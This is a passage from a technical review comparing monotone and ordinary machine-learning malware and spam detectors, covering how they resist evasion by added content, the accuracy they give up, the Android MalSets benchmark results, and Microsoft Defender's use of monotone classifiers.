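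On malware, the constraint lowered the detection rate by 8 to 10 points, while false positives stayed about the same. Fleshman and colleagues consider this an acceptable tradeoff because antivirus companies would rather miss some malware than block legitimate software. But if half of the test files were malware, as the accuracy figures suggest, all four detectors flagged roughly 8% to 9% of harmless files. That is far above the 1% false positive rate at which Incer and colleagues compared their detectors, and the drop in detection could be quite different at such a low rate.

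The non-negative constraint hurt the spam filters more. If the test messages had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the full collections, the precision figures imply that the non-negative filter blocked about 7% of legitimate mail on the 2007 collection, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary filter, and about 15% on the 2006 collection. Few people would accept either rate. Raising the threshold would block less legitimate mail, but it would also lower detection rates that are already well below those of the ordinary filters.

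Still, the ordinary filters caught no spam under attack. Fleshman and colleagues also compare their results with an earlier defense that split each message into parts. Under a weaker attack on the 2006 collection, that defense caught 74.3% of spam, while the non-negative filter caught 82.0%.

Results on newer files are less favorable. In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained both versions of MalConv and tested them on files collected in 2022. The ordinary version reached 98.6% accuracy and the non-negative one 88.4%, so the gap had grown to about 10 points. In four black-box tests, attacks got about half of the malware past the non-negative version, but at most a quarter past the ordinary one.

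This isn't a clean test of monotonicity, because several of the attacks changed existing bytes, and a guarantee about additions doesn't cover those changes. Saha and colleagues also describe the defense as constraining only the last layer and MalConv as ending in a softmax, and either choice allows added content to lower the score. The results do show that a detector called "non-negative" can be easier to evade than the ordinary version.

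### A penalty instead of a ban

A ban on negative weights also excludes "unless" rules that are useful when nobody is attacking. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) tried to keep some of that benefit by discouraging negative weights without forbidding them.

The experiment used 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malware, and a network with two hidden layers. The white-box attacker could add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. The attack succeeded for 96.7% of the malware against the ordinary network and for none of it against the network with only non-negative weights. Without an attack, both networks missed 6.29% of the malware, but the false positive rate was 0.75% for the constrained network and 0.21% for the ordinary one. Kouzemtchenko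 trained the constrained network for three times as long, so the comparison may slightly favor it.

The softer version added a penalty to the training objective for each negative weight, in proportion to its size. Even the best network trained this way missed more malware, raised more false alarms and let more attacks succeed than the fully constrained one. Kouzemtchenko suggests that a small negative weight in one layer adds little to the penalty, but a large positive weight in the next layer can multiply its effect. For example, a weight of −0.01 followed by a weight of 300 lowers the score by 3. Penalizing the values inside the network instead of the weights didn't help much either.

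### Scores that rise as a program runs

A detector in a sandbox or on a user's computer can log a program's actions as they happen. The log only grows, so a monotone detector's score can never fall while the program runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, working mostly at the antivirus company Kaspersky, trained such a detector on 2.9 million logs and tested it on another 1.2 million.

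Their detector groups events with the details they share, such as a file name, into patterns. A layer with non-negative weights turns each pattern into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest number in each position across all patterns. It then appends counts of common events and passes the combined list to a monotone network. A new event can add patterns or extend existing ones, but can't remove any.

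| Detector | AUC on complete logs | AUC in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9998% | 51.1% |
| Monotone, linear | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Monotone, deep network | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Monotone, min-max network | 99.4% | 99.4% |

On complete logs, the ordinary detector ranked about 2 in a million pairs of harmful and harmless programs in the wrong order. The best monotone detector misranked about 6,200 in a million. That difference could matter a great deal at a low false positive rate, but Chistyakov and colleagues report only AUC.

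For real-time use, the researchers judged each program by its highest score at any point, because a security product would stop the program as soon as its score passed the threshold. By this measure, the ordinary detector was barely better than guessing. Its scores fluctuated, and many harmless programs looked suspicious at some point before later events lowered their scores. The calculation was slow, so this result comes from only 1,000 logs.

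A simple way to make an ordinary detector monotone as the log grows is to keep its highest score so far, which never falls. The result suggests that this works badly unless the detector was trained under the constraint from the start. It doesn't rule out other ways to use an ordinary detector in real time, such as waiting until the score has stayed high for a while. Training on partial logs is difficult because there is no clear way to label the beginning of a malicious log, before the program has done any harm.

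The rising score also makes decisions easier to explain. In one example, ransomware encrypted one file after another, and the score passed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program there would have saved the remaining files.

### Learning the attacker's options from examples

Incer and colleagues relied on experts to decide which features an attacker can lower. With ERDALT, short for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation", Gimenez and colleagues try to learn this from examples of attacks. Each example consists of a malicious program P and an altered version P′ that does the same thing. The difference between their feature lists is

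δ = φ(P′) − φ(P).

ERDALT first passes the features through a linear layer L, which replaces them with weighted sums and adds no constants. A monotone network then turns these sums into a score. Training fits both parts together and minimizes three things:

- errors in telling malware from harmless programs;
- negative numbers in L(δ), for all the example attacks;
- mixing of different features, so that L combines them only where this helps.

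For example, replacing a call to CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx changes their counts by δ = (−1, +1). If L adds the two counts, L(δ) = 0 and the score doesn't change.

When an attacker applies several transformations in a row, with effects δ₁ to δₙ, linearity gives

L(φ(P′)) = L(φ(P)) + L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ).

If none of the added terms contains a negative number, no input to the monotone network decreases, so the score can't decrease either. Gimenez and colleagues use this to prove that ERDALT is robust if the attacker's transformations have only finitely many possible effects and training includes all of them.

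The guarantee covers any combination of the effects in the training set, but real attackers can make new kinds of changes, which can lower the score. The assumption of finitely many effects is also a poor fit for the EMBER features for Windows programs, which include each character's share of a program's text. If 10% of the characters are the letter "e", adding 100 other characters lowers that share to 5% in a program with 100 characters of text, but only to 9.9% in one with 10,000. The same edit therefore has a different δ in almost every program. Training also penalizes negative numbers in L(δ) but doesn't rule them out, so some may remain even for the example attacks.

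### Results on two sets of features

Gimenez and colleagues trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs. They tested the detectors on 4,611 other harmless programs and 55,000 malicious ones from families absent from the training data. They compared the several thousand EMBER features with 40 they chose because attackers can't easily lower their values. The 40 include the number of sections in the file, the number of imported functions, and signs that someone has removed a signature.

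To test robustness, they took 200 malicious programs that each detector had flagged and ran eight black-box attacks on each, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. "Resisted" in the table is the share of programs that none of the eight attacks got past the detector:

| Detector | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: resisted | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
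| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbor detector gives each program the label of the most similar training examples. Every attacked program got past the nearest-neighbor detector with EMBER features, but only 6.5% got past the same detector with the 40 features.

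On EMBER, the monotone network resisted fewer attacks than the ordinary one. Attackers can lower many EMBER features, so the proof doesn't apply, and the constraint reduced accuracy without protecting the detector. With 200 programs per detector, the difference between 71.5% and 82.0% is probably not due to chance. For the boosted trees, the difference is only three programs, which could easily be chance.

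Gimenez and colleagues then used EMBER to compare defenses that all had access to the same 1,033 example attacks. Adversarial training adds malware altered by attacks to the training data, labeled as malware. Feature selection keeps only the features whose values did not decrease in any of the examples.

| Defense on EMBER features | AUC | Resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
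| Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer and ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (linear layer and monotone network) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, boosted trees | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Feature selection, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection, boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Feature selection, monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |

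Monotonicity hurt the network when its input was the original features and helped when its input was the output of the linear layer. This fits the theory, since the layer is meant to produce numbers that attacks can't lower. ERDALT also had a higher AUC than the ordinary network. But simpler methods did as well or better. Adversarial training resisted about as many attacks as ERDALT with a higher AUC, and an ordinary random forest on selected features resisted all of them.

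### Features or constraint?

These experiments include the comparison that Incer and colleagues left out. Boosted trees had an AUC of 97.5% on all EMBER features. Keeping only the features whose values never fell lowered it by about 4 points, to 93.8%, and adding the monotonicity constraint lowered it by about 7 more, to 86.7%. Moving from EMBER to the 40 features instead lowered the AUC by about 5 points, and the constraint then lowered it by another 16.

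The same split may not apply to the 13 points that Incer and colleagues lost, because their data, features and measure of performance were different. Still, the split is a reason to doubt that the missing features explain most of that loss.

The loss on the 40 features is probably especially large because of program size. Many of these features are counts that tend to be higher in large programs, including harmless ones. An ordinary network can learn that many imports, together with an intact signature and a normal header, suggest a harmless program, but a monotone network can only treat more imports as more suspicious or ignore them.

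Better features can reduce the loss in detection that the constraint causes. When Kargarnovin and colleagues applied non-negative weights, MalConv's detection rate on ordinary malware fell from 93.1% to 84.4%. Mal2GCN, which uses counts instead of raw bytes, fell only from 97.2% to 95.1%.

Almost all of the measured resistance in the experiments by Gimenez and colleagues came from the selected features. Ordinary boosted trees resisted attacks on 75% of programs without these features and on all programs with them, so the constraint could not increase resistance further. Gimenez and colleagues consider the ordinary random forest on the 40 features the best compromise. It had an AUC of 94.6% and resisted every attack on 98.5% of programs.

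An ordinary detector can learn to lower the score when a feature rises. If it has learned that malware usually imports few functions, an attacker who finds this out can import more. The monotone detector on the 40 features doesn't have this weakness, provided that the experts were right about which features attackers can lower. Its AUC is lower in exchange for this protection against attackers who know the detector, and researchers can't measure the protection well with black-box attacks.

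### What a 60-second attack can show

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker ran out of time or ideas. The 60-second limit also makes slow detectors look better, because a trial-and-error attack gets fewer tries against them. Even a detector that withstands attacks on a random sample of 200 programs may still be vulnerable, since an attack that works on 1.5% of programs would fail on the whole sample about one time in twenty.

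None of the eight attacks was designed for the detector it was tested against. When Chen and colleagues tested monotone trees on PDF malware, a standard attack did poorly, but an adapted version got every file past them. Kouzemtchenko found a similar problem with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's outputs. The retrained network seemed to resist most white-box attacks because they could no longer find a useful gradient, but 95.3% of the altered apps that had fooled an undefended network also fooled the distilled one.

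ERDALT's training examples and the test attacks seem to come from the same public software package, so its 96.0% mostly applies to familiar kinds of attack. A more informative test would use kinds of attack that were absent from the linear layer's training data, and an attacker who knew the layer's weights.

Commercial antivirus products also consist of more than a single classifier. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer system modeled on what antivirus companies disclose about their products. It first compares a file with known malware, then applies a classifier to the file's contents, and runs the program in a sandbox only if the classifier is unsure. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively, and the tests revealed weaknesses that don't appear when researchers test each detector separately.

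One of these weaknesses is the lower threshold on the classifier's score. A file that scores below it passes without running in the sandbox, so an attacker only has to get the score low enough once. A monotone score would prevent this for malware that starts above the lower threshold, as long as the attacker can only raise the feature values.

Windows programs aren't ideal for measuring how much monotonicity itself hurts a detector's performance, because only some of their usual features can be made safe against additions. Herzog and colleagues point out that this is possible for lists of imported functions but not for byte histograms or header values. They chose Android apps for their experiments partly because a standard Android feature set consists entirely of items that an app either contains or doesn't.

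## A four-year Android benchmark

The standard Android feature set comes from Drebin, a 2014 malware detector. It describes an app as a set of text strings, each naming something in the app, such as a permission, a system function or a network address. The median app in the benchmark by Herzog and colleagues has 199 of these strings. Adding code can only add strings, so every feature is monotone.

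### Apps and monthly updates

The benchmark contains 224,965 apps that developers uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024. An app counts as malware if at least two antivirus products flag it, and about one app in ten meets that condition. The main measure of performance is F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

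Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, and a detector's precision and detection rate are both 38%, so its F1 is also 38%. The detector catches 38 malicious apps, misses 62, and wrongly flags 62 of the 900 harmless ones.

The apps come from an extended version of Hypercube, a data set introduced in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025). Chow and colleagues took every app from a single store because mixing stores can make detectors look much better than they are. When they took harmless apps from one source and malware from another, five detectors had F1 scores between 81% and 94%. After they swapped the sources in the test data, the scores fell below 9%, because the detectors had learned to tell the sources apart.

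Herzog and colleagues imitate a security team that updates its detector every month:

1. Each detector trains on all the apps from 2021.
2. From January 2022, it scores each month's new apps.
3. The researchers reveal the correct labels of 400 of these apps, usually the ones the detector is least sure about, as if analysts had examined them by hand.
4. The detector trains on the new labels before the next month begins.

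The researchers tuned the detectors' settings on data from the first half of 2022. Their results cover the following 30 months and are averages over five training runs.

The study compared its own designs with twelve existing detectors, including linear models, decision trees and neural networks. Only one of the twelve, a set of boosted trees modeled on the detector by Incer and colleagues, is monotone. All twelve use the same 10,000 strings, chosen from the 2021 apps.

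### Five attackers

All five attackers copy pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. They draw on a collection of 33,280 pieces and can add up to 100 to each app. They differ in what they know and how they choose:

- **Blind random:** adds pieces at random, without knowing which strings the detector uses.
- **Informed random:** also chooses at random, but only from pieces that add a string the detector uses.
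- **EvadeDroid:** tries random pieces and keeps those that lower the score.
- **AdvDroidZero:** uses the detector's scores to guide a more organized search.
- **White-box:** knows the whole model and always adds the piece that lowers the score most.

Herzog and colleagues used records of which strings each piece adds, including side effects from code it brings along, instead of building the altered apps. They call this a stress test. A real attacker might struggle to fit 100 pieces into one working app.

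The white-box attacker got all detected malware past nine of the eleven existing non-monotone detectors. The best of the eleven was RAMDA, which also flags apps whose features look unusual, but the attacker still got 64.4% of detected malware past it. Even the blind random attacker succeeded 62.3% of the time on average against the non-monotone detectors.

*DeepTrust* (2025) reports a similar drop in detection on another Android benchmark, where the attacker edits the feature list directly and can see the detector's scores. An ordinary neural network detected 75.4% of unaltered malware, 15.3% after up to 25 feature changes and 5.2% after up to 100. Adversarial training raised the last figure to about 10% but also raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to between 1.1% and 1.6%.

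### When small weights aren't enough

Sec-SVM, the linear detector that limits the size of each weight, was also among the nine that failed completely. In their original experiments, Demontis and colleagues set the false positive rate at 1% and let a white-box attacker change more and more features. The detection rate fell to 60% after two changes for the ordinary detector and after fifteen for Sec-SVM.

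The two results are compatible because the attacker in the Android benchmark can make far more changes, adding up to 100 pieces of code that can each add several strings. The blind random attacker even succeeded slightly more often against Sec-SVM (68.5%) than against the ordinary linear detector (66.8%). One likely reason is that Sec-SVM spreads its negative weights over many strings, so a random piece of harmless code is more likely to contain some of them.

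### Detectors that add up evidence

Herzog and colleagues trace much of this weakness to the way detectors combine features. A linear detector adds up the weights of an app's strings. An ordinary neural network does something similar in its first layer. If x is the list of yes/no features and W the table of weights, then

Wx = the sum of the columns of W that belong to the strings in the app.

In effect, the network assigns a list of numbers to each string and adds the lists together. To check this, Herzog and colleagues rewrote DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, as an explicit sum over strings. The rewritten detector gave exactly the same results without retraining.

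A sum gives an attacker two ways to hide malicious evidence:

- **Cancellation:** Suppose the malicious strings contribute 3 to one of the network's internal units. Two harmless strings that contribute −2 each bring the total to −1, and a ReLU activation turns this into 0. The evidence has disappeared before it reaches the next layer.
- **Accumulation:** Suppose another unit lowers the malware score by twice its own value. Twenty harmless strings that each add 0.1 raise the unit to 2 and lower the score by 4, although each string alone has little effect.

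In DeepDrebin, the average share of apps that activated a malware-indicating unit fell from 28% to 13% under the white-box attack, while the average share that activated a harmlessness-indicating unit rose from 18% to 29%.

Decision trees don't sum their inputs in this way, but the white-box attacker also got all detected malware past the ordinary trees, so summing is only one source of the weakness.

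### MalSets

MalSets replaces the sum with maximum pooling followed by a linear head with positive weights. Before pooling, a general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network shortens each list to 200. Herzog and colleagues don't retrain the encoder.

The encoder solves the problem that fixed lists of strings miss many of the strings in later apps. Of the distinct strings in the test period, 85% never occur in the 2021 apps. The 10,000 strings that the other detectors use cover only 27% of the strings in a typical app from the test period. MalSets can use every string, including names that developers invented after the detector was first trained.

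Let rⱼ(S) be the highest number at position j for an app with the set of strings S, and wⱼ the head's weight for that position. If an attacker adds a set of strings o, the score changes by

Σ wⱼ × max(0, rⱼ(o) − rⱼ(S)).

Every weight wⱼ is positive and no maximum in this formula can be below zero, so the score can't fall. In an example with two positions, the weights are 0.5 and 2, the original app has the values (3, 1), and the added strings have (2, 4). The first position stays at 3 and the second rises from 1 to 4, so the score rises by 2 × 3 = 6.

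The white-box attacker can also use the formula to calculate quickly and exactly how each piece of code would change the score. In a typical case, about two thirds of the available pieces left the score unchanged.

The guarantee applies to each month's detector separately. An update can change the weights, so the same malware may score lower the next month even if nobody has altered it.

### What each part contributes

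The table follows the path from DeepDrebin to MalSets:

| Detector | F1 without attack | White-box attack success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, only output layer non-negative | 17.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, all weights non-negative | 13.1% | 0% |
| Text encoder and maximum pooling, unconstrained head | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

The 0% results follow from the proof, so the attacks mainly test whether the software works as intended. The experiment's main finding is how much F1 each design keeps.

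Constraining only DeepDrebin's output layer lowered its score by 20 points and did not prevent any white-box evasion, because added strings could still cancel evidence in the earlier layers. With maximum pooling but an unconstrained head, the attacker succeeded by raising the pooled values that push the head toward classifying an app as harmless.

DeepDrebin's F1 of 13.1% with all weights non-negative probably exaggerates the damage from the constraint. About 9.5% of the apps in the test period are malware, so a detector that flags every app would have an F1 of about 17%. Lowering the threshold would therefore have improved DeepDrebin's score. MalSets is also trained differently, with extra weight on malware. When Herzog and colleagues trained it with DeepDrebin's procedure, its F1 in the tuning months fell from 76.9% to 65.8%. Part of the gap between the two monotone detectors therefore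 comes from training rather than design.

The choice of pooling matters less than the diagnosis might suggest. A version of MalSets that sums the numbers instead of taking the maximum had an F1 of 36.3%, only 2.1 points lower than the original. This version is also monotone, because its small network never outputs negative numbers. Replacing the linear head with more flexible monotone designs gave F1 scores between 36.4% and 38.5%, so the linear head isn't limiting MalSets' performance.

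Without an attack, MalSets had a higher F1 than ten of the twelve existing detectors. Its lead over several of them was less than one point, which is within the variation between training runs. The best existing detector, DRMD, reached 43.6%.

### Comparing the costs

The share of F1 that a detector loses when it becomes monotone is one way to measure the cost of security. The first four rows below are the comparison that Herzog and colleagues emphasize, and the last two are variants of MalSets from the same experiments:

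| Design | Unconstrained F1 | Monotone F1 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20.2% |
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 13.1% | 64.9% |
| MalSets with only the 10,000 strings | 42.9% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| MalSets with sums | 37.8% | 36.3% | 4.0% |

Herzog and colleagues conclude that MalSets loses the smallest share of its F1 under the monotonicity constraint, but both variants lose a smaller share. The version with sums loses little mainly because it is weak even without the constraint. The remaining F1 is more useful than the share lost for choosing a monotone detector, and MalSets keeps a much higher F1 than the other three designs.

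They attribute part of its advantage to the open vocabulary. If a harmless app contains all of a malicious app's usable strings, no monotone detector can flag the malicious app and pass the harmless one. This problem affects 32% of malware with the list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and only 3% with all strings, because most malware then has at least one string that sets it apart. A detector doesn't have to miss all of that 32%, since one large harmless app can contain the strings of many malicious ones.

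The open vocabulary raises the monotone detector's F1 from 35.0% to 38.4%. It raises the unconstrained detector's F1 even more, from 42.9% to 48.1%, so the relative loss in F1 from the monotonicity constraint doesn't shrink. A fixed list of 100,000 strings works just as well, with monotone detectors that use maximum pooling reaching 38.6% with the text encoder and 40.5% without it.

The open vocabulary has a clearer benefit for deciding which apps need an analyst's attention. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) describes a measure of how well a detector's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct decisions. A score of zero means every mistake has lower confidence than every correct decision. MalSets scored 6.7, compared with 10.4 for the version with 10,000 strings and 7.9 for the one with 100,000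 strings and the encoder. The unconstrained version did better still, at 4.2, so monotonicity also makes it harder to choose which apps to check by hand.

Monotonicity lowered F1 much less soon after training. In the first half of 2022, MalSets had an F1 of 76.9%, against 79.3% for its unconstrained version, a relative loss of 3%. These figures may be slightly inflated because the researchers tuned the settings on the same months. Over the following 30 months, the average loss was 20.2%. The experiments don't show why the gap widened, but a test on recent apps alone would have made the loss from monotonicity look much smaller.

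### When attacked apps enter the training data

In practice, some altered malware will reach the analysts, and the detector will learn from it. Herzog and colleagues simulated this by letting a white-box attacker alter all malware from January 2022 onward. One version of the attacker stops as soon as the app is no longer flagged, while a more careful version keeps adding code until the detector classifies the app as benign with enough confidence that analysts are unlikely to examine it.

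Each entry for an attack gives F1, then the attack success rate:

| Detector | F1 without attack | Attacker stops early | Careful attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 5.5%, 85.8% | 3.4%, 90.0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 17.4%, 55.4% | 17.7%, 49.5% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 32.3%, 26.0% | 34.1%, 20.7% |
| MalSets, unconstrained | 48.1% | 36.7%, 24.5% | 30.3%, 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4%, 0% | 38.4%, 0% |

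Learning from attacked apps helped some detectors a great deal. The white-box attack had reduced the unconstrained version of MalSets to an F1 of 2.3%, but after learning from attacked apps, that version came within two points of MalSets against the attacker who stops early. Detectors are unsure about malware that has only just passed the threshold, so analysts are likely to label it.

Which version is better then depends on how much malware is attacked. If the unconstrained version's F1 falls linearly as the attacked share rises, MalSets would pull ahead at a share of roughly 21% if attacked apps never entered training, 54% against the careful attacker and 85% against the one who stops early. The last two figures are probably too high, because a detector trained on fewer attacked apps would learn less from them.

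MalSets has the same F1 in all three columns, presumably because the attackers add code only if it lowers the score. They find no such code, so they leave the malware unchanged. The test therefore doesn't show how MalSets would change if attackers padded their malware anyway and analysts labeled the results.

### Low scores on a single data set

An F1 of 38.4% is too low for a detector to work unaided, and even the best unconstrained detector reached only 48.1%. MalSets and its unconstrained version also each lost about 0.8 F1 points a month during the test period, despite the monthly updates.

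The data set accounts for some of this. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on an earlier version, without any attacks, and found average F1 scores between 27% and 46%. When they kept the same amount of malware but far fewer harmless apps, the scores rose to between 55% and 61%, because fewer harmless apps produce fewer false alarms. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro found that F1 declined severely on Hypercube, mildly on one other Android data set, and not at all on two more.

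Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets only on Hypercube, so nobody knows whether monotonicity would reduce performance less on data that changes more slowly. The reduction could also differ at a fixed false positive rate, because two detectors with the same F1 can raise very different numbers of false alarms. The simulated attackers only added code and did not try to corrupt the training data.

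## Monotone detectors in Microsoft Defender and in combination

Microsoft has used monotone classifiers in Defender, its antivirus software for Windows, since late 2018. In a July 2019 blog post, the company credited research by Incer and colleagues as the inspiration. When Defender finds an unfamiliar file, it sends a description of the file to a cloud service, which runs many classifiers on that description. The monotone ones are logistic regression classifiers without negative weights, so they ignore features typical of harmless files.

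According to the post, malware authors usually test new versions against antivirus software on their own computers until one goes undetected. Because the classifiers run in the cloud, attackers have to test where Microsoft can watch them. The monotone classifiers are meant to stop a different trick, adding harmless-looking features to malware.

By July 2019, Defender had three monotone classifiers for different kinds of attack. One of them "uniquely" blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month, which presumably means no other part of Defender would have blocked it. Microsoft also says the monotone classifiers detect less malware overall than an unconstrained one, so it runs them alongside its ordinary classifiers.

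### Malware with a valid signature

Microsoft's main example is code signing. A certificate authority checks a software company's identity and issues a certificate, which the company uses to sign its programs. Some attackers pose as real registered businesses to get certificates. The attackers behind LockerGoga, ransomware that hit industrial companies in early 2019, signed it with a certificate from a trusted authority.

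Most signed programs are harmless, so an ordinary classifier can learn to lower the score of any program with a valid signature. Microsoft's monotone classifiers ignore certificates, so signing LockerGoga didn't lower its score.

The detector built by Incer and colleagues counts a signature as evidence that a program is harmless only if the signer is on its list of trusted companies. A key stolen from one of those companies would therefore help an attacker, but a certificate in the name of a little-known business wouldn't. Microsoft's approach resists both attacks, but it also ignores signatures that do indicate a harmless program.

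The post also discusses an attack in which researchers got well-known malware past a machine-learning detector by appending text strings from a computer game to it. Microsoft calls its monotone classifiers "key to preventing this type of attack" but doesn't report testing them against it.

### What the company's figures leave out

The post gives no false positive rate, which matters at Defender's scale. In a talk titled *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Microsoft staff Parikh, Stewart and Treit (2018) said the cloud service received about 2.3 billion queries a day. If nearly all of these were about harmless files, the 1% rate that Incer and colleagues aimed for would cause about 23 million false alarms a day. The speakers also mentioned a Defender classifier with a false positive rate of 0.0001% at a high threshold, which would cause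 about 2,300 false alarms a day. Microsoft hasn't published how much malware its monotone classifiers catch at such a low false positive rate.

The figure of 200,000 devices is also hard to interpret without a controlled comparison, because almost any new classifier with different features or training data would catch something the others miss. To measure the contribution of monotonicity, Microsoft would have to add an unconstrained classifier with the same features and training data and count what only that classifier blocks. The figure is also small compared with the 5 billion threats a month that Defender catches, according to Microsoft's June 2019 post *Inside out*, although counts of devices and threats aren't directly comparable.

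A monthly average can't show how attackers responded either. The first monotone classifier had been running for less than a year, and the post doesn't report whether the number of unique blocks rose or fell in that time.

Microsoft still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" in product documentation written after a 2023 industry test, but the sentence is identical to one in the June 2019 post, so it is weak evidence about what Defender runs today. At Kaspersky, Chistyakov and colleagues described a research experiment and didn't report using their monotone detector in a product. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) reports that a form of adversarial training, using automatically generated altered malware, increased the retention of malware samples at high confidence by 19%, but this kind of training carries no guarantee.

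### Flagging when either classifier does

Incer and colleagues tested a simple way to run an ordinary and a monotone classifier together, which is to flag a program if either of them flags it. Let o(P) and m(P) be the decisions of the ordinary and the monotone classifier, with 1 for "flag" and 0 for "pass". The combined decision is

f(P) = max( o(P), m(P) ).

Two properties follow:

- **Detection under additive attack can't fall below the monotone classifier's detection rate.** If m flags a program P, it also flags every P′ that an attacker can make by adding content. So m(P′) = 1, and f(P′) = 1 whatever the ordinary classifier decides.
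- **The false positive rate is at most the sum of the two rates.** Every harmless program that f flags is one that o or m flags. Adding the two rates counts the programs that both flag twice, so the exact rate is the sum minus this overlap.

In one of their tests, the monotone classifier caught 51.43% of malware and the ordinary one caught 69.36%. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three by subtraction:

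| Flagged by | Share of malware | Share of harmless programs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone classifier | 51.43% | 0.42% |
| Ordinary classifier | 69.36% | 0.79% |
| Either | 71.89% | 1.00% |
| Both | 48.90% | 0.21% |
| Monotone classifier only | 2.53% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary classifier only | 20.46% | 0.58% |

The combined false positive rate is 1.00%, below the maximum of 1.21%, because the two classifiers share some false positives. They also agree on most of the malware, so the monotone classifier adds only 2.53 percentage points of detection when nobody is attacking.

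By adding content, an attacker can evade the combination only with the 20.46% of malware that the ordinary classifier alone flags. Some of this malware may still be detected, because content that gets it past the ordinary classifier can also raise the monotone score above its threshold.

The next table compares the combination with the detectors that Incer and colleagues trained to run alone on the same data:

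| Detector | False positive rate | Detection without attack | Guaranteed detection under additive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 73.70% | none |
| Either flags | 1.00% | 71.89% | 51.43% |
| Monotone | 1.10% | 61.55% | 61.55% |

The combination gives up about 2 points of ordinary detection for a guarantee that covers half of all malware. The monotone detector alone guarantees about 10 points more, because it doesn't have to share its false-positive allowance with another classifier. This fits the earlier result that no detector beats the best monotone one against unlimited additions.

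Suppose attackers pad a share q of malware, and padding always defeats the ordinary detector. The ordinary detector then catches 73.70(1 − q)% of malware, the combination catches (71.89 − 20.46q)%, and the monotone detector still catches 61.55%. Ignoring the small differences in false positives, the combination catches the most malware when q is between about 3% and 51%.

Incer and colleagues repeated the test on all five of their dates, with the monotone classifier set to a false positive rate of about 0.5% and the combination to about 1%:

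| Training data up to | Ordinary alone | Either flags | Guaranteed by the monotone part |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 68.1% | 77.9% | 55.3% |
| July 2013 | 85.0% | 85.1% | 74.3% |
| November 2013 | 73.7% | 72.4% | 53.1% |
| February 2014 | 69.3% | 66.3% | 47.8% |
| June 2014 | 76.9% | 74.0% | 49.5% |
| **Average** | **74.6%** | **75.2%** | **56.0%** |

On average, the combination detects slightly more than the ordinary classifier, but only because of March 2013, when it detected almost 10 points more. On the other four dates it detected 1.8 points less on average, and its false positive rate was slightly higher than the ordinary classifier's (1.0% compared with 0.9%).

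### A test by independent attackers

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, a larger system of this kind that the team entered in a Microsoft competition. Defenders had to catch at least 90% of ordinary Windows malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%. Attackers then tried to get 50 pieces of malware past each defense without breaking the malware. They could submit files and see the decisions, but knew nothing else about the defenses.

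PEberus flags a file if any of its ten components does. One component is a set of monotone boosted trees that use absolute counts of short byte patterns. Added bytes can't lower these counts. The other components include four ordinary classifiers, a set of hand-written malware rules, and a check for files that resemble previously detected malware.

With so many components, each can raise only a few false alarms. If ten components each flag 0.1% of harmless files, their combined rate cannot exceed the 1% limit. At 0.2% each, it could exceed the limit if they rarely flag the same files.

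The organizers found that, of the attack files that still worked as malware, 23% got past PEberus, 58% got past the runner-up, and 94% got past an ordinary baseline classifier. One team used an automated search to choose content from harmless files to add to its malware, but none of its files got past PEberus. The most successful team hid the malicious code instead and got all 50 pieces of malware through.

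The monotone component may not be what stopped the added content, because PEberus also flags files with unusually large appended data, repeated sections, or content in gaps that are normally empty. Quiring and colleagues didn't report a test without the monotone component, so its contribution is unknown.

### Learned stacking

Microsoft says that Defender combines its monotone and ordinary classifiers by stacking, which means training another classifier, the combiner, on their outputs. If one classifier is often wrong about a certain type of file, the combiner can learn to give it less weight. Stacking can therefore overrule a false alarm, which an "either flags" rule can't do.

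However, a combiner that can overrule a false alarm can also overrule a correct detection. Suppose o and m are now scores between 0 and 1, and the combiner flags a file when

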